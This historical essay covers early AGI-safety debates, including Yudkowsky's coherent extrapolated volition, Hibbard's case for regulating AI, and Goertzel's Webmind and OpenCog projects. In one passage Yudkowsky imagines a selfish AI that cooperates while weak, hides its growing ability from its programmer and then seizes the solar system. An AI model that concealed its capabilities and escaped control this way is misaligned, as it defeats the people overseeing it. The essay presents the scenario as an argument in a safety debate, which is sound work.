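Nobody had built anything that could test this prediction, and Yudkowsky described part of the theory as very tentative. The cancelling can also fail, because a prejudice that most people share against a small minority adds up much as altruism does. Yudkowsky expected the AI to discount shapers such as hatred, but it would then need a standard for deciding which parts of human nature to discount.

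That standard would initially have to come from the programmers. The AI needed to start with a preference for altruism, a distrust of rationalization, and a decision to absorb its programmers' moral reasoning and correct it. Programmers who wanted an obedient AI could leave these out. The design therefore let conscientious builders give up power over the AI's values, but could not force others to do so.

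### One vote each

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried another way of referring the question back to humanity. He imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguished Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to everyone alive and to moral questions as well as factual ones. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It acts where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of wishes to count as well as the number of people who held them, so a mild and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one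 held by 10%. He also thought it should be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions were too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

Eliezer Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only as a starting program, whose first task was to find out what humanity would rather run in its place. Within two days of writing the essay, he worried that his rules for weighing wishes might make the starting program too hard to replace. He left the doubt in the published text and warned that in 2005 he might scrap the idea.

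Under this scheme the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky proposed to test advice about what the AI should do by deleting the adviser's name from it before reading. Someone called Dennis may think it fair for him to own the world, but without his name he has to recommend a general policy, and few people would recommend obeying whoever makes such a claim.

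People occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answered that they would fail technically and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He was more worried about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers" with venture capital, because the outcome would be just as fatal and they were far more likely to build one first.

But he then supposed that the terrorists were brilliant enough to solve the technical problems and cautious enough to fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. One of them imagines an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence, and asks what advice would stop even him from ruining that future. Another proposes telling him to follow the Qur'an, but the group realizes that he would never accept this. They need advice general enough to correct errors that he cannot see, and the best way to persuade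 him to take it is to point out that he would want them to follow it too.

Yudkowsky put himself in the American's position and asked what such terrorists would tell him. He thought they would advise him to extrapolate a wiser self rather than trust his present one. They would also want him to include the whole world, since they could not get him to include only Muslims. Because Muslims were only about a quarter of the world's people, the terrorists would ask for an extrapolation long enough that, they expected, everybody else would see the truth of Islam. Both sides could then accept the same procedure, each expecting to win.

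The argument resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. It is a good argument against writing one's own creed into an AI, but it persuades only people who already doubt themselves. To accept it, a religious believer must also treat human wishes, however idealized, as the final authority, and many believers would say that this is the point in dispute.

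*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) retells the story so that the fundamentalists and the atheist discover they share a single extrapolated volition. The paper rejects this picture on the grounds that people's actual morality is particular to their own culture. The retelling overstates the agreement. In 2004 the two sides agreed on a procedure, and Yudkowsky left its result open. He wrote that he didn't know whether two equally cautious projects would still have something to fight over. The criticism is still fair, because a procedure that ends in disagreement gives the AI little to act on.

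### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky was not sure that people in the present should have a veto over the future. Looking at a program's predicted outcome before starting it for good seems sensible, because the program might carry out its instructions perfectly and still produce something terrible. But he imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today.

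Yudkowsky's tentative solution was a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would inspect the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no. The Judge could stop the AI but not edit its plans. He set the same limit on the programmers: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could refuse to go on, or vote to dissolve the AI, but they must not adjust a running extrapolation until it gave the answer they liked.

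A team with an off switch can use it to choose among futures by rejecting one outcome, changing the design and looking again. Yudkowsky thought the programmers should have about three tries, which he put at 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since the base-2 logarithm of 3 is about 1.6. Sixteen tries would give 4 bits, and he thought one should be extremely reluctant to go that far. Capping the number of tries limits how finely the team can choose, but it doesn't limit the stakes, because a single bit could decide whether billions of people live well or badly.

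Yudkowsky was not certain that a Last Judge would be necessary, and thought a finished theory might supply some other form of verification. A correspondent named Christian Rovner worried that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to take away the rights of the other 20%, and Yudkowsky admitted that this was "a real possibility". He would not write a bill of rights into the starting program, because that would amount to the programmers taking over the world, and because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. The remaining protection was the Last Judge, or whatever check the theory eventually required.

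The Judge would have been the most important appointment the Institute ever made, yet the essay says very little about how to choose one. Yudkowsky did see that the position was dangerous. He wanted the imaginary al-Qaeda team to surround its Judge with safeguards, in case the team learned that humanity would end up atheist and was tempted to interfere. An American team might be similarly tempted by the opposite result.

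### What the builders still decided

Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers would choose the starting point, and that even leaving everything to humanity would be a decision. They had to define volition well enough for the AI to look for a better definition. Different acceptable starting points might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard.

He did not think this gave anyone a reason to fight. A bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the next billion years, and he joked that he would choose the program's random numbers by rolling dice and then auction the dice on eBay. But a programmer, unlike the bird, can be chosen for their opinions and can often predict which outcome a design choice will favor.

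One example is the choice between extrapolating humanity's wishes collectively and extrapolating each person's separately. Rovner, a libertarian, would have preferred an AI that gave each person power over their own life and no one else's. Yudkowsky chose to pool everyone's wishes because that choice was easier to reverse. Humanity's combined volition could later decide to let each person go their own way, but separate volitions could not rewrite the rules between them. He also feared that an infant's own extrapolated wishes might not include growing into a human being. His reasons were careful, but the choice still settled a large moral question, at least at first, and Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to start with a design that allowed coercion.

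It was also unclear whether humanity's wishes would agree enough to guide an AI. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought they probably would not. He pointed out that if the Institute's program shut itself down in that case, as planned, nothing would stop another group from building a superintelligence by another method. A shutdown protects humanity only while the group that built the AI is well ahead of everyone else, or while someone can make the others stop too.

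More recent writers tend to rely less on extrapolation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) plans for many actors with different aims rather than assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV requires someone to solve the whole extrapolation problem first. The paper proposes a minimum standard, including accuracy and honesty, that even humanity's idealized wishes could not override. Yudkowsky had refused to add such a standard because the builders would choose it.

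### Would the best researchers be the safest?

The design could not force unwilling builders to be careful. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky counted instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who he expected would be the most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI.

He made this claim while arguing against regulation. He expected legislators to prefer rules that sounded absolute, such as an "unbreakable" version of Asimov's laws, and to see an AI's ability to correct its own goals as a loophole. An inspector might check that a design included certain features, but not that the programmers had been honest with themselves. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, meaning code divided into clean, separate parts. Programmers who did not understand modularity would write code that only looked modular. He thought a review board would help only if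 at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board might do harm by imposing its ideas on the rest.

His doubts about inspection are more convincing than his faith in the leading researchers. People who are good at making an AI powerful are not necessarily good at making it safe, and a project may be ahead partly because it spends less time on safety. Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take no more than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. If it took much more, the careful projects would fall behind.

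The same paper gives another reason to doubt the claim. Yudkowsky argued that as computing power grows, building an AI takes less intelligence, but making it Friendly does not. Eventually any good hacker might be able to build one. The first person to succeed would then be less likely to be wise, just as the danger was growing. His 2004 remark about brilliant young researchers shows that he already thought brilliance offered little protection.

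### Hibbard's case for a regulator

Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (9 May 2003) attacked this reliance on researchers. (SIAI stands for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.) He wrote that history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions, but he thought individuals would not be in charge. The breakthroughs might come from researchers who wanted to serve everyone, but wealthy organizations would hire them, buy their work or read it in public journals. Governments might seize it, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5,000,000,000 computers rather than "$5,000 computers on researchers' desktops", and the organizations that owned those expensive computers would decide what the AIs valued. Companies would choose profit, and governments political and military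 power.

If Hibbard was right, the Institute was vetting the wrong people, because a kind and brilliant programmer makes little difference if an employer sets the goal and can replace anyone who objects. He wanted a public movement strong enough to win democratic elections, and an agency to monitor AI projects and enforce rules on them. A week later he added that powerful institutions could define the vague terms in Yudkowsky's guidelines, such as "valid" and "good", to suit themselves.

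Yudkowsky replied within a day that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was people doing it by accident. He argued that somebody who meant to use an AI for profit or conquest would not understand it well enough to succeed, so anyone fighting over its values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them themselves. He also said that the Institute was a nonprofit and that he would not sell out at any price.

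Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions about AI that he thought Hibbard was making, and said he disagreed with them all. Hibbard answered point by point on 11 May.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". An intelligent system understands the long-term effects of what it does. |
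| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organizations will get the essential ones, because important algorithms have never stayed secret for long. |
| There is no seed AI and no hard takeoff, and everyone's AI improves at about the same rate. | He never said this. His book discusses how to train young AIs and how AI might evolve. |
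| Anyone can specify an AI's morality, and doing so is easy. | He never said that building a safe AI was easy. |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People already expect officials to regulate nuclear power. Regulating AI will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and the conflict of interest over them outweighs the builders' greater competence. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

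Some of these points are misreadings, as Hibbard complained, but two matter a great deal. One is the speed of the takeoff. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later argued for open development, suggested that Hibbard's safeguards suited a gradual takeoff, while the Institute was worried about a hard one. On 26 May, answering objections from Yudkowsky's side, Hibbard said he expected intelligent machines to be decades away, and a very rapid rise in intelligence to come years or decades after that. That delay would leave time for politics, unlike a hard takeoff.

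The other question was whether officials could judge a design. Hibbard argued that government employees were not all stupid, since some had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He also wanted designers to bear the burden of proving their designs safe. This works tolerably well for nuclear reactors, because engineers broadly agree on how a reactor fails. In 2003 there was no such agreement about AI. An honest regulator who demanded proof of safety might have had to refuse everyone, which would have amounted to a ban, and Hibbard himself thought that prohibiting AI was impossible.

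Hibbard also wanted the people who taught young AIs to be well-adjusted, open to public monitoring and subject to the same screening as people who control major weapons. The Institute's requirements page listed ability and devotion, but Hibbard wanted someone outside the project to investigate applicants.

### One enforceable rule

On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said no previous advocate of regulation had met this challenge.

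Hibbard admitted he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement, but produced a draft three days later. It covered any machine that learns and can perform at least a set number of mathematical operations per second, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup>. The draft required such a machine to have human happiness as its only initial goal. Experts on human behaviour would train it to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language.

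He sketched two ways to enforce the rule. In the stricter version, only a government project could build such machines. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, and police would recruit informers among outlaw programmers. The milder version would also license private projects and place government inspectors in their design teams. The US National Academies of engineering and science would oversee design reviews, and treaties could create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

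Yudkowsky argued that a euphoric drug would satisfy the goal, and so would vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. He said the system would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace human beings with something easier to please. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would understand that happiness depends on family, freedom, health and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

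They were still arguing about this in June 2006, after Yudkowsky had criticized Hibbard's idea in a draft book chapter. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled him out because Hibbard had published the one quoted. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would not be stupid enough to mistake a smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell them apart, but that did not settle which it would count as a good example of happiness. The training pictures do not contain the rule the trainers had in mind. He recalled a story about a US Army neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks but had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard thought a machine could learn to agree with the general human consensus if its training rewarded it for doing so.

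Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange, since more intelligence helps a machine pursue its goal but doesn't ensure that the goal is the one its trainers meant. The exchange also supports his 2001 warning about forcing one theory on every project. By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted to fix in advance how a machine recognizes happiness, and preferred that it keep learning.

But Yudkowsky had changed his mind even more. In the same exchange, he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. If a project had followed his theory in 2003, it would have built a design he later gave up. Inspectors able to demand evidence or delay a launch might have been useful then, even if they had no correct theory themselves. The licensing half of Hibbard's draft can therefore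 be sound even though his rule about happiness failed.

The two men also disagreed about who had the right to decide. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy does not make anyone infallible, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard replied that everyone would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute. CEV gives each person an equal say, but only through what a machine built by a few programmers predicts they would want. Hibbard wanted people to consent in the ordinary way, while they could still withdraw their consent.

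Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how it would get others to use a friendly design without government action. The first plan was very unlikely to succeed. In his 2005 critique, he had doubted that the Institute could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense, and he thought the government would take over its project if it succeeded.

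### The forecasts in 2026

Hibbard's forecast about ownership has held up well. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which spend billions of dollars on computing, and more than a billion people use AI. These companies decide what behaviour to train into their models, although they reward helpful and harmless answers and don't directly reward profit. Hibbard was also largely right that the essential algorithms would spread, since Chinese developers release open models only some months behind the best.

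His estimates have proved wrong. He expected chip technology to reach its limit at around 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, and guessed that a machine performing 10<sup>15</sup> would be significantly more intelligent than a human being. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, but it is not a superintelligence.

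Yudkowsky had hoped to get there first with a small team and a deep theory, but that did not happen. He had also warned in 2003 that the largest computers were dangerous because they might let people build AI by brute force without understanding it, which is fairly close to what happened. Developers get much of a model's ability from enormous amounts of training, and cannot fully explain how the result works. This makes the inspector's job different from the one either man imagined. The design of a modern model reveals rather little about what it will do, so officials, like its builders, have to test the trained system.

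## Companies and open-source projects, 1997 to 2012

Webmind, a company with a staff of 130, had tried to build an AGI and run out of money by the time Yudkowsky and Hibbard began arguing about regulation in 2003. Ben Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science, led it. A second company, Peter Voss's Adaptive AI, was hiring in Los Angeles. Both men posted to the SL4 list, but they recruited much as other software start-ups did, looking for people who could do the work and would accept low pay.

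### Webmind

Goertzel returned to the United States from Australia in early 1997 to create a program that could read the internet, understand much of it and add new information of its own. He hoped it would help bring about a "global brain", an intelligence made up of the world's people and computers. He had met Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, online, and her family provided seed money in early 1998. She became the company's first chief executive. The company, which also used the name Intelligenesis, had six founders. One was an old college friend of Goertzel's, and others lived in Norway, California and Melbourne.

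In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described how the staff grew from there. He wrote it a week after the company closed, while looking for money to carry on, so his praise for the team and its software should be discounted somewhat. But he was candid about how casual the hiring was. He thought a global team should build the seed of a global brain, and he recruited the best people he could find anywhere on Earth. They worked in New Zealand, Australia, South Africa, Romania, Siberia, Georgia and Arizona as well as New York, where he found few people skilled in advanced computer science. At one point, 60 of Webmind's 130 staff were in the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte.

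The Brazilian office began in the summer of 1998, when Cassio Pennachin, a 21-year-old student, answered an advertisement on an obscure website for software jobs and offered to work free for a month to prove how good he was. Goertzel found him an outstanding manager as well as an excellent engineer, and let him build a team. The Brazilians became known for asking politely whether they might make a few changes to a colleague's code, then returning a completely new program a few days later. Goertzel joked that three of the original lines would be left. In autumn 1999 he gave the Brazilian team the job of rebuilding the core of the AI.

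A month's trial is a better test of a programmer than most interviews, because the employer sees real work. It also partly avoids a problem that worried Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could rank abilities above their own. Goertzel could judge Pennachin's ability by looking at his code. But a trial suits a student better than someone with a family to support, and it doesn't show much about whether a person can be trusted.

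Goertzel valued originality more than degrees. Webmind employed people with doctorates, but he thought it easy to assemble "knowledgeable and competent PhD's with no imagination". He liked people who had taught themselves a subject or spent years on a project in their spare time. Pei Wang, the first paid employee, brought his own half-finished thinking machine, and much of it went into Webmind's design. Anton Kolonin had been working in Novosibirsk on a program that he, too, called Webmind. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had become a researcher at Bell Labs without a bachelor's degree. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also worked at Webmind, although Goertzel does not mention him in his account.

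Goertzel does not describe any test of character or motives either. But in October 2000 he told the SL4 list that the staff had held long debates about "Webmind morality" on an internal mailing list, in between bug reports and new employees' questions about Java. He thought programmers could make an AI compassionate by having its happiness rise when the programs around it were happy, but he worried that one selfish program could then take advantage of all the others. A global authority might in theory let only compassionate programs onto the internet, but he was sure this would fail because nobody owned the internet. He preferred that compassionate programs refuse to deal with selfish ones, though he admitted that it would be hard to tell them apart.

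Goertzel worried about "evil humans using AI in evil ways". He was not very concerned about an AI turning evil on its own, because he thought AIs on the internet would grow up serving people rather than fighting for survival, and so expected them to have no built-in urge to attack. The risk of human misuse would seem to be a reason to vet staff with some care, since an employee with a copy of the program is well placed to misuse it, but Goertzel apparently did not draw that conclusion.

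The managers of Webmind Inc. planned to finish their AI Engine, which they intended to have true human-level intelligence, in mid-2002. Until then the company tried to support itself by selling simpler products, such as a market predictor and a program for sorting documents, but few customers bought them. When internet shares collapsed, a foreign media company backed out of a promised investment after eight months of negotiation, and much of a replacement deal fell through because of a minor scandal involving one investor. Goertzel and the other technical executives spent days at a time deciding which of their friends to dismiss. Employees on work visas risked deportation. The Brazilian staff, who had heard little about the trouble, learned from a short email that it was their last day.

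Goertzel blamed bad luck and his own hiring. He wished he had employed fewer isolated people and built small local teams. He also thought he should have hired visionary marketers, even if it meant losing a few "super-brilliant mad scientist software engineers". But marketers could not have fixed the engine, which had more than 750,000 lines of code and hundreds of settings that affected each other, and was hundreds of times too slow even to teach. One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines. Goertzel said it had taken years of research to learn which 5,000 lines to write, but the episode gives some support to those on the lists who saw little value in a large team.

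A failed project also has very little control over what its staff know. A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working on the engine unpaid. One employee went home to Bulgaria to build his own thinking machine, which he expected to take three months, and another planned to build one while wandering around Europe. If the engine had been as close to completion as Goertzel believed, these departures would have been the kind of leak of dangerous knowledge that Muehlhauser later feared. They did no harm, most likely because the design was much further from human-level intelligence than the departing employees thought.

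### Novamente, OpenCog and Adaptive AI

Goertzel began looking for new money almost at once. In *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001), written in June 2001, he offered investors a start-up that would apply AI to biotechnology, and donors a nonprofit called the Real AI Institute. He expected the start-up to be much easier to fund. He went on to build a company, Novamente, where Pennachin and Bugaj worked with him on a new AI design. Part of its income came from practical applications of AI, including the analysis of genetic data. Goertzel once estimated that he could spend only about 30% of his time on pure AGI.

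In 2008 some of Novamente's code became the basis of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. The Singularity Institute helped fund its start, as Goertzel recalled in an essay republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He became the Singularity Institute's Director of Research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The Singularity Institute's support was odd, given that it had promised in 2004 to wait for a proof of benefit to humanity. The support shrank when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, which suggests that it had depended more on who was in charge than on settled policy.

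An open-source project has even less opportunity to vet people than a company does, because anyone can take the code without applying for a job. OpenCog's maintainers could reject bad contributions, but they could not stop people they distrusted from using the code. By 2010 Goertzel was doing very little of the programming, and in early 2012 he thought perhaps half of the design had been turned into working code.

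In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, posted to the SL4 mailing list on 10 December 2001, Voss (2001) said he wanted programmers of every level from trainee upwards. He said they did not need experience in AI because the project covered "totally new territory". Less than two hours later, a software tester on the list asked for a low-level programming job, mainly to get more experience, and another reader, who had led major software projects, offered a résumé. Two weeks later, in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, Voss (2001) invited possible employees, partners and investors to one-day sessions in San Diego, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would present his model of AGI and his business plan. This friendly approach reached people, including the tester, whom Yudkowsky's requirements page would probably have put off.

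A year later Voss needed only one or two more people, full-time in Los Angeles, to design and run tests of the system's general intelligence. His notice mentioned the low pay but no check on character or motives. In April 2005 the company advertised for a chief technical officer to hire and manage up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists, now that more than three years of research had produced a proof of concept (Dienes, 2005, *Job*).

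Justin Corwin, a member of the staff, argued on SL4 that year that several people should work on an AGI's core design. Lifeboat Foundation's *Justin Corwin* describes him as a self-taught programmer and "AI psychologist" who worked mainly on the cognitive side of the system's behaviour. Like Webmind, the company moved towards products. Voss launched a separate business, Smart Action, in 2008 to sell the technology, and ran Adaptive AI until 2017, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*.

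### Raising an AI

Goertzel thought developers would learn how to make an AI moral by raising one, so he did not insist on specially gifted or trustworthy builders.

Goertzel (2002) proposed to instil values in an AI partly by programming and partly by teaching through experience. He argued that fixed moral rules would not work because a program able to rewrite itself could delete or reinterpret them. Yudkowsky also wanted people to teach the AI, but the two men disagreed about how to arrange its values. Yudkowsky's design put Friendliness to humans at the top and treated everything else, even the AI's own survival, as a means to it. Goertzel believed that stable minds keep their most abstract values at the top and the more concrete ones below. He thought concern for one species was much too concrete for the top, and that an AI that rewrote itself was extremely likely to overturn the arrangement.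 He believed Yudkowsky considered this kind of failure fairly unlikely, but added that nobody had a theory good enough to calculate the odds.

Goertzel saw the lack of a theory as a reason to experiment. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) weighed a future with a self-improving AI that valued happiness, growth and choice against one with an AI dictator that kept the peace and stopped people from building anything too dangerous. He tentatively preferred the self-improving AI, but wanted much more research with primitive AIs to understand the risks of both.

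His view makes recruitment much easier. If nobody can work out a theory of AI morality in advance, a company has no reason to wait until it has hired someone who can. It needs people who can build an early system and people who are good at teaching it.

Yudkowsky objected to this in an email exchange about Novamente in the early 2000s. Goertzel had said he was not at all sure an informal theory of AI morality would be enough, but that he would have to work with real systems to find out. Yudkowsky answered that without a theory, Goertzel could not know whether he needed one, because some mistakes give no warning.

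He imagined a programmer who believes that morality is just rational self-interest, and that an AI can only improve at a steady rate. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. While the AI is weak, it gains more by cooperating, so it does, and the programmer sees what the theory predicts. Eventually the AI realises that it could do better by taking everything. It also realises that the programmer expects it to become no cleverer than Einstein, so it hides its progress. It offers to design a better antibiotic if it may experiment with proteins, and a year later it has turned the solar system into computing hardware.

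This is a strong objection to learning by experience, since the AI's upbringing goes well up to the disaster. Closer observation would not help unless the observer already knew what to look for. But the example does not show that most mistakes are of this kind. Yudkowsky based that broader claim on unpublished theory that he said would take at least a book to explain. He still wanted Goertzel to give the claim some weight as an expert's judgement.

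Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the hard part was. Goertzel thought it was getting an AI to work at all, and expected moral understanding to come from the experience. Yudkowsky thought that building an AGI and building a Friendly one were different problems, and that a team might solve enough of the first to feel very enthusiastic while making no progress on the second.

Yudkowsky also wanted builders to have a genuine fear that their own theories were wrong, which is hard to specify in a job notice. Goertzel said he was short of time, since he had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding and then had a paper to finish. Yudkowsky replied that nature makes no exception for tired and overworked researchers. He was right, and this is perhaps the best argument in the exchange against leaving AGI to a small company, because a well-meaning founder who has to meet a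 payroll may have no time to look for flaws in the design.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel gave his side at length on 29 October 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). Readers influenced by the Institute had been telling him on his blog that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. He called the belief about Friendliness the Institute's "Scary Idea". He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, but not that it was highly likely to do so unless somebody first proved the design safe.

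Unable to find a clear published argument for the idea, he put one together himself:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI whose values are only roughly human may soon lose all respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
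- Unless the AI's design is provably Friendly, a hard takeoff will very probably produce something that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows from these premises, and he found the point about random minds reasonably plausible, but he was much less convinced by the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had changed a great deal over time and taken many forms. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe, because the proof would depend on the current understanding of physics and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had.

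He wanted developers to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot servants, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build a limited AI to watch over everyone, though he did not explain how humanity would make that decision.

The disagreement affects whom a project should hire. If the Scary Idea is right, anyone who builds a working AGI is a danger, however kind they are, and a responsible project should employ theorists until their work is finished. Goertzel pointed out that the Institute was doing no practical AGI work for this reason. If his own view was right, theorists working alone would have nothing to study.

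Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) returned to the essay in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a correspondence from January to March 2012. Goertzel complained that people at the Institute kept telling him about random minds, although nobody was proposing to build one. He planned to give an AI a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. He said that when he pressed the Institute's people, they retreated to the much weaker claim that there was some risk and it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he would stop his work if anybody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

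Muehlhauser conceded that although the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through it. The admission was awkward for an organization that had spent a decade telling others how careful they needed to be. The lack of a published argument does not show that the idea is false, and Goertzel was relying on intuition too.

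Goertzel's intuition was that a very intelligent machine would not keep a very stupid goal, such as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He argued that a real system has habits and unconscious processes as well as explicit goals, so it might drift away from such a goal as it interacted with the world. Muehlhauser thought the machine would be unlikely to change its goal, and he has the stronger case, since an AI would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had. Even if Goertzel was right about drift, his argument doesn't show that the AI would drift towards something people like.

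Goertzel also thought the typical participant in Less Wrong, the online community that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, was already very rational but relatively poor at understanding others. Muehlhauser agreed that plenty of them should spend more time on social skills. This is a serious weakness in a team that means to raise an AI like a child, because the AI would learn morality from its teachers. It matters less on the Institute's view, which was that even a warm teacher cannot repair a flaw in the design.

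### The case for many eyes

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and his Novamente colleague Joel Pitt compared developing AGI openly with developing it in a secret installation staffed by people picked for brilliance and moral uprightness. They preferred the open approach but described this as an intuition they could not demonstrate.

Goertzel and Pitt distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, however virtuous their members. Such a group can lose control of its project if someone subverts its leaders, outsiders use force, or a member defects for power, for money or after a quarrel. Careful selection makes defection less likely but does little about the other dangers. They also thought that a closed project gets much less criticism. They cited Linus's law, the open-source maxim that "given enough eyeballs,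 all bugs are shallow", and added that outside theorists cannot find the flaws in a design they have never seen.

The maxim works best for visible faults. When a word processor crashes, users complain and some stranger knows how to fix it. The selfish AI in Yudkowsky's example behaves well while people are watching, and its fault lies in a theory that those people may share. A stranger is still more likely than a colleague to question the theory. Yudkowsky had done this for Goertzel and found what he took to be a fatal flaw, but Goertzel did not accept the criticism.

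Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists or other malevolent people could copy an open AGI project and turn it into something terrible. They took some comfort from the fact that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already available to them, apparently because people who join such groups seldom have the skill to turn published research into working technology. This comfort may not last, because they also predicted that better hardware and programming tools would make AGI much quicker to develop, which would allow less skilled people to build it.

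Yudkowsky considered careless people a bigger problem than malevolent ones because there are so many more of them. He had argued since 2001 that growing computer power makes an AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly. Published AGI code therefore helps a well-meaning group build a dangerous AI that it would otherwise know too little to build. Many reviewers may improve the original project, but they cannot make someone who has copied the code adopt their corrections.

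Goertzel and Pitt thought no one could guarantee Friendliness, so they offered nine ways to make it more likely. Six of them depend largely on what people or institutions do.

| Proposal | What people or institutions would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the AI the capacity for every kind of ethical understanding | Little beyond the design work |
| 2. Teach it ethics in ways that suit its stage of development | Teachers follow their own principles and explain their praise and blame |
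| 3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals | Little beyond the design work |
| 4. Keep early self-improvement relatively slow | People take part as the AI changes itself |
| 5. Link it closely to the global brain | Many members of the public train it online and tell it what they value |
| 6. Build consensus between opposing views | Moderators bring opponents together for long, civil discussions |
| 7. Create a community of AIs that support and correct each other | Little beyond the design work |
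| 8. Advance AGI software and ethical theory together | Researchers revise both at each stage |
| 9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later | Researchers begin serious work while progress is still slow |

None of the nine proposals in Goertzel and Pitt's "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" covers whom a project should employ. The closest is that an AI should see its teachers follow their own principles in a variety of situations. Hibbard had wanted strict screening for such teachers. Goertzel and Pitt relied more on having many teachers, since one bad teacher among thousands would have less effect. They also suggested giving more weight to people whom other users seek out. This amounts to vetting by popularity, which a charming but malicious person could pass.

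The sixth proposal was their alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. They thought people should work out humanity's shared values by talking to each other, rather than leave the job to a program. They modeled this on a method that had helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents explored possible futures together in great detail. The result would combine the essence of each view, and everyone involved would have to agree that it included enough of their own. This would give people a say while they could still object, as Hibbard had wanted, but the proposal did not explain how to do it with several billion participants before the first AGI arrived.

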